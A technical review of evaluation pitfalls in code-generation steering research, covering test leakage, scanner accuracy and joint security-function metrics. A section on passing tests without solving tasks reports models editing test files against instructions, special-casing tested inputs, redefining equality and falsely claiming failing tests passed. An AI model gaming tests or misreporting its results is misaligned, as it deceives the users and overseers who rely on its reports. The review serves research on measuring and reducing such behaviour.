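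This format comes from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced MBPP. It also checked whether showing the tests inflates the score. With only the function's name in the prompt, the model solved 43.2% of problems, where a problem counts as solved if at least one sample passed. Adding one assertion raised this to 55.2%, and adding all three raised it to 58.4%. Most of the benefit came from the first assertion, which shows the model what kind of arguments and results to expect. If the model had been copying the listed answers, the second and third assertions should have helped a lot more. The paper concludes that overfitting to the tests was generally not a problem.

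That was reasonable for the model of the time, but it doesn't carry over to a model that someone has since pushed toward passing tests. In *Dr. Boot* (2025), researchers repeatedly trained a model on its own successful programs with all three tests in view, and it began to write one if statement per test. They then showed it only the first test and hid the other two. *PaT* (2026) warns of the same test leakage, especially for methods that select or revise programs.

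Steering for a higher correction rate also pushes the model toward passing the tests, though much more weakly than training does. This is a particular worry here because Tahimic and Cheng found that steering toward correctness shifted the model's attention from the problem description to the test cases. At the layer where they steer, the test cases' share of attention on the prompt rose by 14.6 percentage points, while the description's share fell. They conclude that the model needs to attend to the tests to write correct code, and recommend prompts with more test examples and shorter descriptions.

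But when the prompt contains the scoring tests, a model that reads them more closely can score higher either because it understands the task better or because it fits its code to the three listed results. In the character-counting example, the model clearly understood the task better. It is unclear which explanation applies to the other ten fixes. Showing the model one assertion and scoring its program on the other two would easily settle this, as would rerunning the eleven fixed programs on new inputs.

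### Thin test suites

Hiding the tests doesn't help much if there are too few of them. To measure how much a small suite misses, Liu and colleagues had ChatGPT write difficult inputs for each HumanEval problem, mutated these automatically into many more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. This raised the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764.1. Across 26 models, pass@k dropped by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had scored below ChatGPT on the original tests scored above it on the larger suite.

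Which tests a suite includes matters more than how many it has. A reduced suite of about 16 tests per problem, chosen to catch the same errors, worked nearly as well as the full suite. MBPP has three tests per problem, fewer than the original HumanEval. An extended version, MBPP+, has 35 times as many tests as MBPP, according to EvalPlus' *Benchmarks*.

Test suites written by experts also miss errors. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, examined 20,375 programs that AtCoder, a programming-contest site, had accepted as correct. They gave five coding agents the problem statement and one correct solution, and asked each to write inputs that would expose errors. One agent's tests exposed real bugs in 589 of the programs (2.9%), and the five agents' tests together exposed bugs in 906 (4.4%). People wrote these programs in C++, so the figures don't measure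 how often a model's faulty Python code passes MBPP's tests.

Adding tests also introduces errors. For the agent that found 589 bugs, the researchers started from 729 reproducible disagreements. They withdrew 125 because the expected output was wrong and 15 because of rounding. Nearly a fifth of the disagreements were therefore false positives, even though each expected output came from a vote among eight accepted solutions. Xie and colleagues also removed 1,094 programs from the five-agent count because every input that broke them violated the problem's rules. A researcher who generates extra tests with a language model and skips these checks will mark some correct programs as broken.

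In a steering experiment with thin tests, false passes are likely to be concentrated among the newly fixed solutions. Running the same tests on steered and unsteered programs avoids this problem only for tasks where the result didn't change. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of wrong programs pass the tests. On easy tasks, where the model is right 90% of the time, about one pass in 450 is false. On tasks that the model nearly always fails, where a new attempt is right perhaps 4% of the time, about a third of the passes are false. All the fixes come from tasks that the model failed before, so they resemble the second case more than the first.

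A small test suite can also hide damage from steering. If a steered program no longer handles empty lists, it still passes when no test uses one. And if a program was already wrong before steering but passed by luck, its failure afterwards isn't a real loss. Running both versions of every program on a larger suite would address these problems. If that is impractical, the 28 programs whose results changed are the ones to recheck first.

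### Passing the tests without solving the task

The if statements in *Dr. Boot* came from training, but current models sometimes do something similar unprompted. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often by rewriting the tests of existing benchmarks so that they contradict the task. For example, the task may ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. A program that does the task correctly fails such a test, so any model that passes has cheated.

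The tested models cheated in several ways. Some edited the test file despite explicit instructions not to. Others added a special case for the tested input, made the program count its calls so that it could return a different answer for the same input the second time, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true. All of these would count as correct solutions in an ordinary benchmark. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark built from real software repositories.

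A UC San Diego thesis, *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, tries to reduce this behaviour with steering. It derives a "cheating direction" by contrastive activation addition on ImpossibleBench tasks and subtracts it from the residual stream at several layers. One configuration steers only while the model processes the prompt, before it writes anything. The other steers throughout. On 103 tasks the results were:

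| | Cheating rate | Legitimate solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| Steering during the prompt only | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| Steering throughout | 1.0% | 13.5% |

Steering throughout almost eliminated cheating, preventing it on about seven tasks, but it also prevented about ten honest solutions, which the cheating rate doesn't measure. The drop in cheating is only partial evidence that the vector represents cheating, because a model that writes worse code will pass fewer tests by any route, including dishonest ones. A special case or an edited test file also has to work. Comparison with a random vector that reduced honest solutions by the same amount would show how much of the drop comes from general damage.

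The thesis also reports results on the subset where the model cheats most. Steering only during the prompt eliminated cheating and left a solve rate of 31.3%, while steering throughout left 6.3% cheating and a solve rate of 50%. The thesis treats these as two qualitatively different trade-offs. The percentages would match a subset of 16 tasks, with 5 against 8 solved and 0 against 1 cheated. If the subset is that small, the two results differ by only three solutions and one cheat. There is somewhat more evidence that the model commits to cheating while it reads the prompt, since prompt-only steering also halved the cheating rate on the full set, though only from about eight cheats to four.

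A steering method meant to reduce cheating on tests should at least do better than a sentence in the prompt. When Zhong and colleagues told GPT-5 to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, its cheating rate on one set of algorithmic tasks fell from 92% to 1%. The same instruction lowered o3's rate only to 33%, so it doesn't solve the problem for every model. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

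A second experiment at first did less harm to the model's other abilities. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model than most in this field. They built their vector from short stories about everyday tasks going badly or well, with no cheating in them, and subtracted it while the model worked on a task with contradictory tests. Without steering, the model tampered with the tests in 97% of runs. Steering at a quarter of the activation's length reduced this to 39% and changed scores on general benchmarks by less than two points. The model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, and it kept trying honest fixes for longer.

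At twice that strength, tampering fell to 0%, the best possible result on the test-based score. But in 13 of 20 runs, the transcripts show that the model repeatedly claimed the test had passed, even directly after output that reported a failure. It had stopped cheating because it no longer recognized that anything was wrong. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also ran the solvable version of the task at this strength, and the model solved it in all 20 runs. A claim that the tests passed is usually true on a solvable task, so this check, which most researchers would run for side effects, could not have revealed the model's failure to recognize errors.

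## Vulnerability scanners: what they flag and what they miss

Functional tests mostly use ordinary input, so steering experiments measure security separately, usually with a scanner. Scanners miss many weaknesses and often disagree with each other. A scanner that misses half of all weaknesses will still show a real improvement, only a smaller one, but it can show a false gain if steering changes which weaknesses it can detect.

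### How a scanner finds a weakness

CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, first turns source code into a database that records, among other things, how data moves through the program (*Security of LLM-generated Code*, 2026). It then runs queries on the database, each written to find a particular weakness. Many queries look for a path from a source, where outside input enters the program, to a sink, a call that is dangerous if an attacker controls what reaches it. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that most rely on tracking data flow.

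Yan and Yao give this example of code injection from the pairs behind their safety vector:

```python
backup_list = request.args.get('backups', '')
backups = eval(backup_list)
```

The first line reads a value from the web request, and the second runs that value as Python code, so anyone who can reach the page can run commands on the server. Here `request.args` is the source and `eval` is the sink. The repaired version changes the second line:

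```python
backups = backup_list.split(',')
```

Now the program treats the input as plain text. No path leads from the request to a dangerous call, so the query finds nothing.

Some scanner rules can detect a flaw from a single line of code. For example, `verify=False` in a web request turns off the certificate check, whatever the rest of the program does. Rules work less well when the programmer left something out. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that missing input validation or authorization checks often leave no pattern for a rule to match.

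A scanner produces a false negative when it misses a real weakness and a false positive when it flags safe code. A single rule can produce both. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) examines a CodeQL rule for programs that check a web address by searching its text for an approved domain name. This check is insecure because an attacker can put the approved name somewhere else in a hostile address. The rule detects the check by looking for Python's `in`, `startswith` and `endswith`. It caught two insecure programs, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged one that was secure.

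### How much scanners miss

*SecurityEval Dataset* (Siddiq and Santos, 2022) presents 130 samples covering 75 types of weakness and uses them to test GitHub Copilot and one other code model. According to the Copilot result cited in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18.46% of the samples, and manual inspection found it in 73.84%. These percentages correspond to 24 and 96 samples, so CodeQL caught at most a quarter of the weaknesses that people found.

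This result applies to older versions of Copilot and CodeQL. The breadth of the dataset also hurt CodeQL's results, because a scanner misses every case of a weakness it has no query for. *Security of LLM-generated Code* found that CodeQL covered only some of the CWEs the paper set out to study. Yan and Yao chose five weaknesses with validated CodeQL queries, so CodeQL probably misses less in their experiment, although they say its false negatives are unquantified.

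A more recent comparison shows that a scanner can report nearly the right share of secure programs and still mislabel many individual programs. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people judged 61% of the generated samples secure, and the scanner Semgrep passed 60% because its misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out. Semgrep agreed with the human label on only 65% of samples, while random labels with the same totals would agree on about 52%. CodeQL passed 80% of the samples and agreed with people on 61%. A vulnerability rate close to the human figure is therefore weak evidence that a scanner is accurate. This matters for a paired comparison of steered and unsteered code, which depends on the individual labels.

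In extreme cases, a scanner finds nothing. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested CodeQL on 90 programs in which a solver (software that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions) had proved a flaw. CodeQL flagged none of them. Its queries for integer overflow (a number growing too large for the space that holds it) need a path from source to sink or a known unsafe pattern. Because the solver had selected these programs, the result shows how badly CodeQL can do outside its rules rather than its typical miss rate.

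A flag is also limited evidence. Only 11.8% of the 246 analysers in the survey are claimed to have found an exploitable vulnerability.

### Three scanners on the same programs

Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, applied three scanners to the output of methods for making generated code more secure. These methods fine-tune the model, change how it selects tokens or rewrite the prompt. None of them is steering, but the scoring problem is the same. In the same set of programs from Qwen2.5-Coder after security fine-tuning, CodeQL found nothing wrong with 98.8%, Bandit (a Python scanner) with 74.8% and Bearer with 65.4%. Much of the gap comes from what each tool looks for. Bearer, for example, reported broken or risky cryptography 200 times.

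To check the scanners' accuracy, Dai and colleagues labelled a random sample of programs from a different fine-tuned model by hand. They describe 44 programs, but the published counts add up to 42:

| Scanner | Caught, of 21 vulnerable programs | Wrongly flagged, of 21 secure programs |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |

The three scanners together found at most 14 of the 21 vulnerable programs, assuming no two caught the same one, so all three missed at least seven. The human labels are also debatable. In the paper's main example of a CodeQL miss, the program runs a shell script that the user names. Dai and colleagues count this as a command injection, although the task had asked for a program that runs the script it is given.

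The scanners can also disagree about whether a method helped. One of the methods, PromSec, keeps rewriting the prompt until a scanner such as Bandit no longer finds a problem. The table shows the share of programs that each scanner passed on a benchmark of 1,140 tasks, before and after PromSec:

| Model | CodeQL | Bearer | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 99.0% → 99.1% | 64.5% → 73.3% | 75.4% → 84.7% |
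| GPT-4o | 99.0% → 99.0% | 64.0% → 68.6% | 74.8% → 74.5% |

For GPT-3.5-Turbo, Bearer and Bandit each passed at least 100 more programs than before, while CodeQL passed one more. CodeQL had initially flagged only 11 programs, so it could pass at most 11 more. For GPT-4o, Bearer passed more programs than before and Bandit passed very slightly fewer.

On a second benchmark, PromSec made the code of two open models more secure according to Bandit but less secure according to Bearer. The scanners may disagree because the rewriting fitted the code to Bandit's rules, though Dai and colleagues don't test that explanation.

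Even when scanners report different numbers of weaknesses, the same method may score best on each. In *Prompting Techniques for Secure Code Generation* (2024), CodeQL found fewer weaknesses than Bandit in the same generated code, yet the same prompting technique scored best on both scanners for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

### Attacking the program instead of reading it

The alternative is to run the program and attack it. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) did this to look for exploitable code among programs that scanners had passed. They began with 1,355 Python files from three collections of security-related code. Bandit and Semgrep flagged 701 files and found nothing in the other 654.

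An agent built on a small language model, gpt-5.4-nano, then examined the 654 files that the scanners had passed, five times each. It kept a suspected weakness only if it appeared in at least three of the five runs, which left 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 files. Another agent, built on the same model, wrote attacks for each one and ran them in an isolated environment. It confirmed 120 of them, again by a majority of five runs. These were in 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654. Including partial successes raises the count to 95 files, or 14.5%.

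The true share in these collections could be higher, because the agents attacked only the files they suspected. But the figure is probably too high for ordinary code, because 106 of the 120 confirmations came from RedCode, a collection of adversarial scenarios. In SecurityEval, which consists of normal programming tasks, the attacks confirmed only 2 of 37 suspicions.

The same model also proposed and confirmed each weakness, and no person checked the results. It confirmed all 29 suspected weaknesses in two categories of weak randomness. Pourleyli and colleagues note that an "attack" in these categories often shows only that the random number generator isn't cryptographic. Two of Yan and Yao's five weaknesses also appear in the study. Attacks confirmed 7 of 35 suspected cases of path traversal and no suspected cases of code injection.

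CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, includes attacks in its test suite. It has 119 tasks in five languages, covering 31 CWEs, and the task descriptions don't mention security. Each task comes with functional tests, security tests and at least two reference solutions, one secure and one insecure. The secure solution passes every test, while the insecure one passes the functional tests but fails at least one security test. Together they show that the weakness is real, that the tests can detect it, and that a programmer can avoid it without losing functionality.

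The security tests check what a program does when it runs, so they work however the model wrote the code. One test sends input designed to make the program hang and checks whether it finishes within a time limit. Another runs C programs with a tool that reports reads outside the permitted memory. When GPT-4o wrote 100 programs per task, on average 80.8% passed the functional tests and 50.2% passed both the functional and security tests.

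People have to write and verify the tasks, which keeps the benchmark small, but it can be run on many programs. De Moura and colleagues used it to test 380,800 programs from 32 models. A security test can also have false negatives, because it covers only the attacks its author thought of.

### How misses turn into a false gain

The vulnerability rate V, the share of programs that a scanner flags, depends on three quantities:

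V = r × s + (1 − r) × f

Here r is the share of programs that really are vulnerable, s is the share of those that the scanner catches, and f is the share of safe programs that it flags by mistake. If steering leaves s and f alone, then:

change in V = (s − f) × change in r

So a constant miss rate makes a real improvement look smaller. With s = 0.5 and no false alarms, a true fall from 60% to 40% shows up as a fall from 30% to 20%.

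A scanner can show a false gain only if its detection rate or false-positive rate changes. Suppose 60% of programs are vulnerable both before and after steering, and the scanner never flags a safe program. If it catches 90% of the vulnerable programs before steering but only 30% after, the share of programs flagged falls from 54% to 18%, although the code is no safer.

Steering can lower V without making the code safer if it changes how the model writes a weakness. For example, a program that tests `"example.com" in url` matches the CodeQL rule for web addresses. A program that tests `url.find("example.com") >= 0` makes the same insecure check but uses none of the three constructs that Peng and colleagues list. A steering vector that moves the model from the first phrasing to the second would lower V but leave the code insecure. Steering can also lower V by breaking the program so that it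 no longer contains the risky operation.

Using the same scanner to build the vector makes such a shift more likely. Assume for simplicity that the scanner gives no false alarms, and that a share m of the examples it calls safe are really weaknesses it missed. Let S, M and F be the average activations on truly safe, missed and flagged examples. The difference of means is then:

v = (1 − m)(S − F) + m(M − F)

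The first part points from vulnerable code toward safe code. The second points from weaknesses the scanner detects toward weaknesses it misses. If the same scanner scores the steered programs, steering along either part can lower V.

### What this means for DuoSteer

DuoSteer is Yan and Yao's full method, with both the safety vector and the correctness vector. Besides labelling the safety pairs and scoring the result, CodeQL affects the ranking of attention heads, the choice of examples for the correctness vector and the choice of reported settings. The published percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct correspond to these counts:

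| Weakness | Questions | Flagged without steering | Flagged with DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 70 | 23 | 21 |
| Cross-site scripting | 51 | 28 | 2 |
| Code injection | 51 | 26 | 19 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 51 | 3 | 4 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 51 | 33 | 0 |

Despite the circularity, the counts show that the steered model writes fewer programs that match CodeQL's rules on new tasks, since the test questions come from a different benchmark than the training pairs. Training on CodeQL labels doesn't guarantee a lower V, though. V hardly changed for path traversal, and when Yan and Yao fine-tuned the model on safe, correct examples from the same labelled pool, V for cross-site scripting rose from 54.9% to 70.6%.

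The number of real weaknesses that disappeared remains uncertain. Yan and Yao acknowledge this, writing that V "is best read as the detectable-vulnerability rate". The uncertainty is probably smaller where the repair removes a dangerous call. In their pairs for unsafe deserialization, 71% of the safe versions replace such a call with another one. If the steered model does the same and the new call is safe, the weakness is gone. For cross-site scripting, the most common repair adds a check, and CodeQL has to determine whether that check is sufficient.

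The choice of scorer can also affect comparisons between methods. Yan and Yao added a list of pitfalls to the prompt, which lowered V for unsafe deserialization to 11.8%, compared with 0% for DuoSteer. Some of that difference may come from scoring with CodeQL, because DuoSteer was fitted to CodeQL's labels and the prompt wasn't.

Scanning the existing outputs with a second tool, such as Bearer or Semgrep, would be an easy check. If it also flagged far fewer of the steered programs, the drop in CodeQL's alerts would be unlikely to come from a change in phrasing that only CodeQL overlooks. If it showed no drop, someone would have to read the programs, because the second tool might lack a rule for that weakness.

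Other researchers already take such precautions. Wendlinger's group uses two scanners. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), which evaluates changes to a model's weights, used corrected CodeQL queries and manual inspection of 40 outputs, balanced between flagged and unflagged. It then repeated the evaluation on a benchmark that adds a second scanner.

Since different scanners can miss the same vulnerabilities, security tests that run the code would give stronger evidence. Yan and Yao's unit tests checked only whether the code worked. But de Moura and colleagues list a revised version of Yan and Yao's benchmark, SeCodePLT, among those that judge security by running the code, so some of the needed tests may already exist.

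A security expert could also read the code by hand for the cross-site scripting and deserialization questions that went from a flagged program to an unflagged one, since there are few enough of them (at least 59). The expert should read these mixed with unflagged programs from the unsteered model, without knowing which model wrote each one, to see whether steering made weaknesses that the scanner misses more common among unflagged programs.

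## Counting security and function on the same output

A model could get a perfect security score by writing only comments. Any intervention that makes the model write emptier or more broken code can raise the score in the same way. To catch this, a researcher has to run the unit tests and the security scanner on the same outputs and calculate the joint rate, which is the share of all outputs that pass both.

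### A comment that raised the security score

Wendlinger and colleagues compared their steering method, SCS-Code, with a much simpler intervention. They put a comment stressing security in front of the code that the model had to complete. These are the results on the CodeGuard+ benchmark for StarCoder2-7b, an open-weight code model:

| | Security rate | Pass rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 61.3% | 73.0% | 45.5% |
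| Security comment | 81.7% | 19.6% | 13.7% |
| Steering | 64.1% | 72.9% | 46.4% |

The comment did far better than steering on the security rate, but it also reduced the number of working programs by nearly three quarters and the number of programs that were both working and secure by more than two thirds. Wendlinger's team found that many of the outputs contained nothing but comments.

On code injection, StarCoder2 had a security rate of 100% and Llama-3.1-8B with steering had a rate of 0%, although neither model produced a program that was both working and secure. Nine of StarCoder2's ten outputs per task were duplicates. The one distinct program that remained failed its tests, but the scanners found no flaw in it. Llama-3.1-8B with steering wrote ten distinct programs per task, of which seven passed the tests and none was secure.

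The comment lowered the joint rate less on Llama-3.1-8B, from 49.7% to 46.2%, while raising the security rate from 65.2% to 70.7%. Fine-tuning can also raise the security rate while lowering the joint rate. SafeCoder, a method that trains a model on examples of secure code, raised CodeLlama-7b's security rate from 69.2% to 79.8%, but the joint rate fell from 42.1% to 25.5%.

### What each rate divides by

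These rates behave differently because they have different denominators. Suppose a model writes n programs for a task. Of these, c pass the unit tests, and b pass the tests and are also free of flagged weaknesses. For the security rate, Wendlinger and colleagues first delete duplicates and programs that don't compile. That leaves u programs, of which s are free of flagged weaknesses. Then:

security rate = s ÷ u

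secure-pass@1 = b ÷ n

secure@1 among passing outputs = b ÷ c

Secure-pass@1 is the joint rate. For larger k, secure-pass@k is the probability that at least one of k programs is both working and secure, calculated using the pass@k formula with b in place of c. For secure@k among passing outputs, the k programs are drawn only from the c that passed.

The security rate is the share of distinct, compiling programs that are secure, so it can rise when fewer programs compile. If a model writes 100 distinct programs, of which 60 compile and 36 of those are secure, its rate is 60%. If only 40 compile after steering and 30 of those are secure, the rate rises to 75%, although the model wrote fewer secure programs. Removing duplicates can also distort the rate. If nine of ten outputs are copies of one insecure program and the tenth is secure, the rate is 50% rather than 10%, because the nine copies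 count once.

Secure@1 among passing outputs requires the program to work, but it leaves out everything that failed. If steering breaks insecure programs more often than secure ones, this rate rises even when the model produces no new secure programs. The published version also calculates the ratio for each task and then averages over tasks, so a task with one passing program counts as much as a task with ten. For StarCoder2 with the security comment, this average is 32.3%, but dividing the joint rate by the pass rate gives 70% as the share of all passing programs that were secure. One likely reason for the gap is that the comment left many tasks with no passing programs. The ratio for those tasks is zero divided by zero, and scoring them as zero would lower the average.

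Secure-pass@1 always divides by n, so a program that fails to compile, repeats another or contains only comments still counts against the model. Wendlinger's team recommend optimising it, and it is the best single measure of the four. However, whether an intervention improves the score can depend on k. On CWEval, which tests security by running the code, the security comment lowered CodeLlama's secure-pass@1 from 19.0% to 13.1% but raised its secure-pass@10 from 38.9% to 51.0%. The comment would therefore hurt a developer who takes the first program but help one who can generate ten and reliably pick out a good one.

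Two interventions with the same joint rate can also produce different kinds of bad programs. Developers will usually notice a program that fails its tests, but they may well deploy one that works and is insecure. The share of working but insecure programs is the pass rate minus the joint rate, so readers can calculate it from any paper that reports both.

### What SCS-Code changed

The next table gives SCS-Code's results on CodeGuard+ without steering and with steering at strength 1. The last column is the pass rate minus the joint rate.

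| Model | Pass rate | Secure among passing | Joint rate | Security rate | Works but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.9 → 53.1 | 45.8 → 50.1 | 33.0 → 34.9 | 62.6 → 62.8 | 19.9 → 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 75.9 → 78.8 | 61.5 → 61.9 | 49.7 → 52.9 | 65.2 → 66.5 | 26.2 → 25.9 |
| Mistral | 73.2 → 76.5 | 57.3 → 60.8 | 44.2 → 48.7 | 62.5 → 64.8 | 29.0 → 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 80.3 → 84.4 | 60.0 → 65.0 | 52.8 → 60.3 | 63.8 → 70.7 | 27.5 → 24.1 |
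| CodeLlama | 68.1 → 65.7 | 57.4 → 62.8 | 42.1 → 48.2 | 69.2 → 72.0 | 26.0 → 17.5 |
| StarCoder2 | 73.0 → 72.9 | 56.3 → 61.0 | 45.5 → 46.4 | 61.3 → 64.1 | 27.5 → 26.5 |

The joint rate rose for all six models, by between 0.9 and 7.5 points, so steering did not raise security scores just by removing the programs' functionality. The StarCoder2 gain is small enough to be noise, since the 95% confidence intervals for its two joint rates are ±1.2 and ±1.5 points. These intervals come from ten runs on the same 91 prompts, so they don't measure how the result would change with other prompts.

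The models improved in different ways. Steering broke some of CodeLlama's programs, but it cut the share that worked and were insecure by a third, as one would hope from a security vector. On Llama 3.1, the joint rate rose by 3.2 points and the pass rate by 2.9, so the net gain came mostly from more programs working, and the share of working but insecure programs hardly changed. StarCoder2's secure share among passing outputs rose by 4.7 points while its joint rate barely rose, which suggests that much of the 4.7-point gain comes from how that measure weights the tasks.

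CWEval gives some independent support, because it doesn't rely on scanners. On CWEval, steering raised the joint rate for all four models tested, by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points. The largest gains were on DeepSeek-Coder, from 16.8% to 20.1%, and Llama 3.1, from 13.6% to 16.8%. The pass rate rose by nearly four points on Llama and fell by about one point on the other three models. The gains in the joint rate were modest, and more than three quarters of the steered programs still failed the functional tests, the security tests or both.

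Steering alone was not the best method on CodeGuard+ either. Constrained decoding, which makes the model include or avoid keywords a developer has chosen, reached joint rates of 59.2% on Llama 3.1 and 62.4% on DeepSeek-Coder, compared with 52.9% and 60.3% for steering. Combining them did slightly better still. In the paper's comparison with SafeCoder on Mistral, the steering figures repeat those of unsteered CodeLlama, apparently by mistake. The table above gives steered Mistral a joint rate of 48.7%, about level with SafeCoder's 49.0%.

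Tuning the steering on the security rate would have made Llama 3.1 worse, a problem Wendlinger and colleagues describe with the remark that "the most secure code is the one that does nothing." At three times the usual strength, the security rate rose to 67.4%, from 65.2% without steering, but the joint rate fell to 48.4%, from 49.3% without steering in the same set of runs.

### A product of two averages

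Yan and Yao also combine security and function into one number. For DuoSteer, they report C(1 − V), where C is the share of programs that the GPT-4.1 judge calls correct and V is CodeQL's vulnerability rate. This product of two averages equals the share of programs that are both correct and unflagged only if CodeQL flags correct programs exactly as often as incorrect ones. The comment-only programs show why that may not hold.

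C and V do limit what the joint rate can be. It can't exceed C, because every program it counts is correct, and it can't exceed 1 − V, because none of them is flagged. At the other end, the flagged programs can spoil at most a share V of the correct ones. So:

larger of 0 and C − V ≤ joint rate ≤ smaller of C and 1 − V

For code injection (CWE-094) under DuoSteer, C is 27.5% and V is 37.2%, which gives the reported 17.2%. Of the 51 programs, 14 were correct and CodeQL flagged 19. The joint rate could be as high as 27.5%, if all 14 correct programs were among the 32 that CodeQL passed, or as low as 0, if all 14 were among the 19 it flagged. The low end is plausible for this weakness because a call to `eval` is often the easiest way to make such a program work. In the SCS-Code experiment, most of the steered Llama's code-injection programs passed their tests, but none was secure.

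Applying the same limits to all five weaknesses on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gives these ranges for the number of programs that were both correct and unflagged:

| Weakness | Questions | Without steering | With DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 70 | 28 to 47 | 22 to 43 |
| Cross-site scripting | 51 | 18 to 23 | 40 to 42 |
| Code injection | 51 | 0 to 13 | 0 to 14 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 51 | 18 to 21 | 27 to 31 |
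| Unsafe deserialization | 51 | 0 to 18 | 48 |

For three weaknesses, the ranges don't overlap, so the joint rate as measured by these instruments must have risen. The increase was at least 30 programs for unsafe deserialization, 17 for cross-site scripting and six for faulty certificate checks. For code injection and path traversal, the published totals aren't enough to tell whether DuoSteer raised or lowered the joint rate. The joint rate for code injection could have moved in either direction, even though C(1 − V) reportedly rose by 4.7 points.

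V alone would be more misleading than the product. When Yan and Yao listed security pitfalls in the prompt, V for unsafe deserialization fell sharply, but C also fell, from 58.8% to 15.7%. Steering with only the safety vector lowered V for code injection but also cut the number of correct programs from 13 to 5. Yan and Yao introduced the correctness vector to prevent such losses, which they could see in the product.

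They could replace the product with the true joint rate without generating new programs. Their significance test resamples the labels of individual questions, so they already have both labels for every program and would only need to count the programs that are both correct and unflagged.

### Three secure-code methods under one test

The gap between a security score and a joint rate also occurs with methods other than activation steering. In *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) re-tested three such methods: SafeCoder, PromSec, which rewrites prompts, and Sven, which puts learned vectors in front of the prompt.

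The re-test used CodeSecEval, a benchmark of Python tasks whose unit tests check both that the program works and that the targeted weakness is absent. Tessa and colleagues scored each program with CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o as a security judge, and the unit tests. They counted a program as secure and functional only if all four agreed. They counted a missing program as a failure, so missing outputs can't raise a score.

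| Method | Scanner's security rate | All must agree | Unit tests alone | Did not run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCoder | 54.6% | 10.2% | 3.0% | 37.0% |
| Sven | 66.3% | 7.0% | 5.8% | 46.0% |
| PromSec | 98.5% | 15.5% | 13.3% | 60.0% |

The first column's figures for Sven and PromSec come from CodeQL. The paper also attributes SafeCoder's 54.6% to CodeQL, but its detailed results list that figure under Bandit and give 64.8% for CodeQL.

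The "all must agree" figures can be too high or too low. A rule that needs every analyser to approve rejects a program after one false alarm, and each extra analyser can only lower the rate. If three analysers each wrongly flag 10% of secure programs, independently of one another, the rule rejects 27% of them. GPT-4o seems to account for most of the drop. It classified 72.2% of Sven's expected outputs as insecure, while CodeQL flagged 13.1%. The fall from 66.3% to 7.0% may therefore overstate how insecure the code was, because it combines broken programs, weaknesses that CodeQL missed and an unknown number of false alarms.

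The figures are also too high to follow from the stated rule. A program that passes all four checks must pass the unit tests, so the combined rate can't be higher than the rate for the unit tests alone, but it is for all three methods. For Sven and SafeCoder, it is almost the same as GPT-4o's own rate (7.0% and 10.1%), so the calculation probably left out the unit tests. If so, the rates under the stated rule would be at most 5.8%, 3.0% and 13.3%.

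One of the paper's stress tests supports the same conclusion. Tessa and colleagues inverted the security advice in PromSec's input, so that a comment such as "validate inputs" became an instruction not to validate them. The share of programs that passed the unit tests fell from 13.3% to 3.1%, and the share that did not run correctly rose from 60.0% to 70.8%. But CodeQL's security rate rose from 98.5% to 99.4%, and the combined figure rose from 15.5% to 17.6%.

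Even without the combined figure, the separate totals show that some programs passed CodeQL but did not run correctly, because the two groups add up to more than the number of programs written. For Sven, CodeQL passed 66.3% of the expected programs, and 46.0% did not run correctly. These add up to 112.3%, but the model wrote only 79.4% of the expected programs, so at least 32.9% were in both groups. That is about half of the programs CodeQL passed. The same calculation gives at least 44% for SafeCoder and 59% for PromSec.

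It is less clear that the security methods broke these programs. Tessa and colleagues say the methods systematically compromise functionality, but the comparison on CodeSecEval doesn't include the same models without them. Sven runs on CodeGen, a family of small and fairly old models. On HumanEval, the 2.7-billion-parameter version passes 14.0% of problems on the first attempt without Sven and 11.7% with it. A model that weak would write many broken programs even without Sven. SCS-Code's results, which include unmodified models, are better evidence of harm from SafeCoder, at least on CodeLlama.

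### Function measured on other tasks

Some studies measure both security and function, but on different programs. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) report that their steering method raised the security ratio of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by 8.9% and its HumanEval pass@1 by 2.1%. They conclude that the method makes code less vulnerable without compromising functionality.

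The method uses one linear probe and one correction vector for each type of weakness. As the model generates each token, the probes check whether its current activations look like those for vulnerable code. The method adds the matching correction for every probe that detects a risk. The corrections shrink exponentially as the program gets longer, because Yu and colleagues found that the accumulated changes could otherwise make the output less meaningful.

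HumanEval's problems aren't security tasks, so the two figures appear to come from different outputs, and we can't calculate a joint rate from them. A model could write safer but broken code on the security tasks and still do well on HumanEval.

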